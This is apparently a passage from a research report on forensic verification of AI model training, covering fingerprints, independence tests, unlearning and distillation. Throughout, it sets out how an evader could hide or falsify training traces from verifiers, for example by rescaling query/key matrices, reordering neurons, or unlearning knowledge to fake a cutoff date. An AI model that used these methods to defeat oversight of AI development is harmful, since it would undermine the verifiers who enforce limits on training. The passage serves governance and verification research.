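The 1% limit is arbitrary, and some of the fine-tunes discussed below went far beyond it.

Removing a trace may also make the model worse and risk exposing the evader in some other way. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Five days of work on 1,000 GPUs might show up in such a register, but an hour would be much easier to hide, and an edit would not show up at all.

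### Edits that don't change any answer

An attention layer compares tokens using the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ of its query and key matrices. An evader can double $W_Q$ and halve $W_K$ without changing this product or any of the model's outputs. Under AdamW, the squared norm of a matrix settles at a value proportional to the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. An investigator who estimated this ratio from the norms would therefore get a value four times too high from $W_Q$ and four times too low from $W_K$.

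The norm of a single rescalable matrix is weak evidence against an evader. An evader may have rescaled the matrix to make its norm match the declared settings, and a mismatch may only mean that an honest developer rescaled the matrix for convenience.

The same problem affects the learning-rate estimate based on curvature. Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1 w_2 x$ and has learned the single data point $x = 1$, $y = 1$. With half the squared error as the loss, the greatest curvature at a minimum is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is 2 when $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and 4.25 when $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = \tfrac12$, although both pairs of weights give the same function.

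Some edits also change the shape of a spectrum. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$(W_Q C)(W_K C^{-\top})^\top = W_Q C C^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

If both matrices start as the 2 × 2 identity and $C$ stretches the first coordinate by 4, the query matrix ends up with singular values 4 and 1, and the key matrix with 1 and 1/4. The stable rank of each falls from 2 to 1.06, but their product is still the identity, with a stable rank of 2. In models that rotate the queries and keys before comparing them, fewer choices of $C$ preserve the outputs, but some uneven stretches still do.

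Feed-forward layers have a similar weakness, which matters because their spectra seemed safer to rely on for identifying an optimizer. Many current models use a gated layer, which computes $D(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux)$. Here $G$, $U$ and $D$ are the gate, up and down matrices, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Scaling one neuron's row of $U$ by $c$ and its column of $D$ by $1/c$ changes the spectra of both matrices but not the layer's output. The gate matrix can't be rescaled this way, because the output of $\sigma$ doesn't scale in proportion to its input.

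### Summaries that stay fixed

A verifier can counter these edits by measuring only what they can't change. For example, reordering neurons multiplies a matrix $W$ by a permutation matrix $P$, which leaves the singular values the same. They depend only on $W^\top W$, and $(PW)^\top(PW) = W^\top W$ because $P^\top P$ is the identity.

| Edit | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons in a layer | The positions of the weights | Each matrix's norm and singular values |
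| Scaling queries by $c$ and keys by $1/c$ | The norm of each matrix | The shape of each spectrum, and $W_QW_K^\top$ |
| Any invertible change between queries and keys | The norm and spectrum of each matrix | $W_QW_K^\top$ |
| Scaling a neuron's up row by $c$ and its down column by $1/c$ | The norms and spectra of $U$ and $D$ | The gate matrix, and the row's length times the column's length |
| Moving scale between a normalization gain and the next matrix | Both of them | The matrix multiplied by its gain |

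*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$ and the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ in a model's first eight layers. It counts two models as related if their fingerprints are less than 24 apart. Reordering the coordinates throughout a model with 1.3 billion weights moved its fingerprint by only 0.005, and invertible changes to the queries and keys in all eight layers moved it by 0.026.

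Even these summaries stay the same only under the edits their designers considered. For example, moving scale between the gains and the next matrices changes $W_QW_K^\top$ unless the verifier first multiplies the gains back in. Nobody has a complete list of the edits that preserve a large model's outputs.

A summary of the weights can also be stable because it isn't very sensitive. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each matrix by how quickly its largest singular values fall off, which doesn't depend on scale. Reordering the neurons in a feed-forward layer reduced the similarity score from a direct comparison of weights from near 1 to 0, but the spectral score stayed at 1. Norm-based measures survived reordering but degraded when the queries and keys were rescaled. The spectral measure matched 98% of 128 derived models to the right one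 of eight base models. But the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92 for similarity to Llama 2, while a copy of Llama 2 with 30% of its weights removed scored 0.89. The measure is therefore good at choosing the closest of several candidates, but no single cutoff would separate derived models from separately trained ones.

A trace that survives further training can still be removed by editing the weights directly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares models by how the spread of their attention weights varies from layer to layer. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes patterns of this kind as difficult to remove, even by continued training. But the fingerprinting method corrects for the model's overall scale and not for each layer's, so rescaling the queries and keys in a few layers would change the pattern without any training.

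### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

The best evidence on how durable these traces are concerns descent, meaning whether one model is a modified copy of another. A verifier might want to check this when a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights.

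The exact test relies on the fact that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two models are independent, the 50th neuron of one is no more likely to resemble the 50th neuron of the other than any other neuron. The investigator matches each neuron in one model with a similar one in the other and checks how closely the matching follows the original order. A model has dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each, so p-values can be extremely small.

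Zhu and colleagues applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share an architecture with 7 billion weights. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. They also checked larger models and confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

Reordering the neurons after fine-tuning defeats the exact test without hurting the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues devised a version for gated layers that withstands this. It matches the neurons of two models by their gate activations, matches them again by their up activations, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering has to move each neuron's gate and up rows together, so it preserves the agreement. The result is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 independent model pairs.

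To simulate an evader, Zhu and colleagues replaced each of the 32 feed-forward layers in a descendant of Llama 2, one at a time, with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate it. The test still detected the relationship in every replaced layer. To check for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four points in training. The lowest of four independent p-values would be that small about 10% of the time by chance, so the 0.03 is not strong evidence of a false alarm.

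Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the matching of neurons altogether. They multiply the matrices that lead into and out of each block, $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Reordering the neurons leaves $M$ unchanged, and so does scaling a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$. Training gives these products a shared component along the identity matrix, even in unrelated models, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

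$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\, I,$$

where $d$ is the width of $M$ and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ the sum of its diagonal entries. They then compare the remainders. In GPT-2-style models with 30 million weights, subtracting the shared component cut the average similarity of unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The score separated every descendant from every unrelated model, including descendants with some weights removed or rounded. It requires two models with the same depth and width.

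### What further training leaves in the weights

Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, had trained on another 750 billion tokens by Zhu and colleagues' count. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, or about $3\times10^{22}$ operations, and the exact test still gave the smallest p-value a computer can represent. In *SELF*, Llemma's fingerprint was 12.7 from Llama 2's. The most distant fine-tuned relative, a coding version of Qwen2.5, was 21.0 from its base model, while the nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away. Zhang, Xu and Zheng set the cutoff of 24 after seeing these distances, and one heavily pruned descendant was just under it, at 23.3.

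The fingerprint's designers also trained Llama 2 specifically to move its fingerprint away from the original. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become unacceptably bad at predicting text. This is encouraging, but the test was brief, and the designers also devised the attempts to break their own fingerprint.

The random starting weights may leave a lasting trace too. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a pattern specific to the random seed that still identified a model's descendants after continued training on children's stories or on code.

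Zhang, Liu and colleagues found almost identical spectra in Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which another developer made by training Llama 3.1 further. If ordinary fine-tuning changes spectra this little, the spectral difference between models trained with AdamW and Muon should usually survive it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found a low-loss path between an AdamW model and a Muon model, which suggests that an evader could deliberately change the spectrum without much loss of quality. But they had to train both models first to find the path, and nobody in these studies has measured whether limited further training could change the spectrum as much.

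### Unlearning facts and passages

Edits that preserve every output can't remove traces that appear in a model's behavior, such as its knowledge cutoff, the passages it can recite or evidence of the order of its training data. Removing these requires at least further training. The test for training order still worked after most ordinary fine-tuning, and the few small models on which it failed had become much worse at predicting general text.

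Developers can use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen material and keep the rest. Most evidence suggests that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a 6-billion-weight model's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to 0 after unlearning, then returned to 78.2 after retraining. Special prompts and rounding the weights to four bits didn't bring the knowledge back, so a verifier who could only ask questions would have missed it.

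*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. The researcher has the model unlearn two sets of facts, retrains it on one set and asks about the other. If the sets are independent, the retraining can't have taught the model the second set, so any recovery must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Retraining the model on the same facts it is then asked about would prove less, because it might be learning them again. The paper cites earlier work that found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods. Two surveys, *SoK* (2025) and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), also conclude that current methods mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

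Retraining doesn't always recover unlearned knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of the five topics it had unlearned. On the other three, the model got only 3 of 60 questions right after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Another method, also meant to resist relearning, reached 58% on one of the paper's measures after retraining. A verifier therefore can't take a failed recovery as proof that the model never had the knowledge.

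The loss of quality also varies by method. In *ReLearn* (2025), human raters scored the fluency of a model's answers at 5.00 before unlearning and at 1.02 and 1.18 after two common methods. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 45.2% to about 44%. A verifier who checked only standard test scores would have missed the damage, but would have found it by asking the model about the forgotten subject. Storing the weights at a lower precision also restored some of the forgotten knowledge.

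Newer methods leave fewer signs. *BLADE* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 0.010, where lower is better, compared with 0.615 to 1.825 for seven other methods. The model did about as well as the others on questions it was still supposed to answer. Retraining also weakened its forgetting, but that retraining used the forgotten material itself, which is the less informative test.

These studies mostly test recall of facts rather than word-for-word recitation of long passages. Reciting a page requires every token to be likely, so a small change to the model could prevent it while leaving much of the knowledge in place. A verifier who suspects that a book was used in training could retrain the model on some chapters and test it on the others. The verifier would need to compare the result with that of a similar model not originally trained on the book, because any model would learn the author's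 style and characters from the retraining chapters.

### Starting again from new weights

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the student starts from new random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's, so the two are independent under the definition used in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Thakur and Khoury measured distilled students directly and found that they scored like unrelated models, although the language-model test included only three students, all small.

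A model described as "distilled" may have started from existing weights. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by further training existing Qwen and Llama models, and in *SELF* their fingerprints were less than 5 away from those of the starting models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its fingerprint is stable under "distillation-related modifications". This need not conflict with Thakur and Khoury's result if the distilled models in the 2026 paper also started from existing weights.

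Distillation into new weights takes a lot of compute. If the teacher is the same size as the student and processes the same tokens, computing its outputs adds about $2ND$ operations, which brings the total to about $2.2\times10^{23}$ in the earlier example. A smaller student or a shorter run would take less compute but would probably produce a worse model. The new run also leaves traces of its own optimizer and settings.

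Behavioral traces may carry over from teacher to student, because a student can learn about a recent event or memorize a famous passage if the teacher's outputs contain it. None of the studies of shared ancestry measured how much of this knowledge the student retains.

### Hiding a trace and planting a false one

Planting a false trace can be harder than hiding a real one, because the evader has to produce a specific result rather than just make the evidence unclear. Sometimes it is just as easy, since anyone can rescale a matrix to the norm that a false declaration implies. Imitating another model's fingerprint seems much harder. When Zhang, Xu and Zheng trained Llama 2 to resemble Qwen2.5, its fingerprint stayed at a distance of about 53 from Qwen2.5's and 6 from that of the original Llama 2, and its perplexity on one collection of text rose to as much as 4,071.

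An accuser can also cheat. Some fingerprints depend on the text an investigator feeds to the models, and Zhang, Xu and Zheng show that a dishonest accuser could choose text that makes unrelated models look alike. Zhu and colleagues' exact test assumes that nobody rearranged the first model's neurons after seeing the second model. Tests of shared ancestry don't show which model came first, so a thief could accuse the victim. A dated record of the weights would show which came first. Similarly, a deposited fingerprint of the transcript would protect the order test from a falsified order.

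A verifier who uses a model's knowledge cutoff to date it should distinguish adding recent knowledge from hiding it. A little extra training on recent text makes an old model look new, but a developer who wants to claim that a model predates a ban has to hide the model's recent knowledge.

Hiding knowledge of a whole period is much harder than unlearning a short list of facts, because the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose unlearning makes a model fail 95% of questions about events after the claimed cutoff, and the answers can't be guessed. If its successes are independent, the model will answer at least one of 100 questions correctly with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The evader could instead train the model to refuse all such questions, but a verifier with the weights could still compare the log-likelihoods of true and false answers.

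### How the traces compare

For several traces, there are only arguments, and no experiments, about how hard removal would be. Reconstructing training images depends on a delicate balance in the weights, which further training on other examples should disturb. How much rounding the weights harms the model depends on the last stage of training, so a developer could alter this trace by changing that stage. A developer could also edit the short vectors of unused tokens to lengthen them, but the model would still fail to repeat those tokens until someone trained it to. Reordering the neurons would prevent an investigator from learning much by simply subtracting the base model's weights, but the investigator could realign the neurons. Mixing in other data would disguise the fine-tuning set more lastingly.

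The table gives the easiest class of change that is known or likely to affect each trace. "Measured" means that a study tested the effect of such a change on the trace.

| Trace | Access needed | False leads | Cost class | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of learning rate to weight decay, from one matrix's norm | Weights | Wrong optimizer or schedule | Edit | Measured for norms |
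| Penalty on large weights, from an exact minimum | Weights, training data | Training that stopped early | Edit (rounding) | Measured in small models |
| Settings predicted by a meta-classifier | Weights, many reference networks | Settings missing from the collection | Edit | Argued |
| Optimizer, from the spectra of single matrices | Weights | Data, architecture, merged models | Edit | Argued from algebra |
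| Optimizer, from summaries that known edits can't change | Weights | Data, architecture, merged models | Further training | Argued |
| Training length, from rounding damage | Weights, some text | Learning-rate schedule | Further training | Argued |
| Order of the training data | Token probabilities, transcript | Unshuffled data, false transcript | Further training, with a large loss of quality | Measured in ordinary fine-tunes |
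| Knowledge cutoff | Answers to questions | Predictable events, web search, refusals | Further training | Measured for small sets of facts, argued for whole periods |
| Memorized passages | Token probabilities | Quotations, predictable text | Further training | Argued from results on facts |
| Under-trained tokens | Weights, outputs | Unknown use of weight decay | Edit for vector length, further training for behavior | Argued |
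| Mixture and size of the fine-tuning data | Weights before and after | Different fine-tuning settings | Further training | Argued |
| Reconstructed training images | Weights | Other datasets that fit the equation | Further training | Argued |
| Shared ancestry, by tests that survive reordering | Weights of both models | Unknown direction of descent | New model | Measured in small models |
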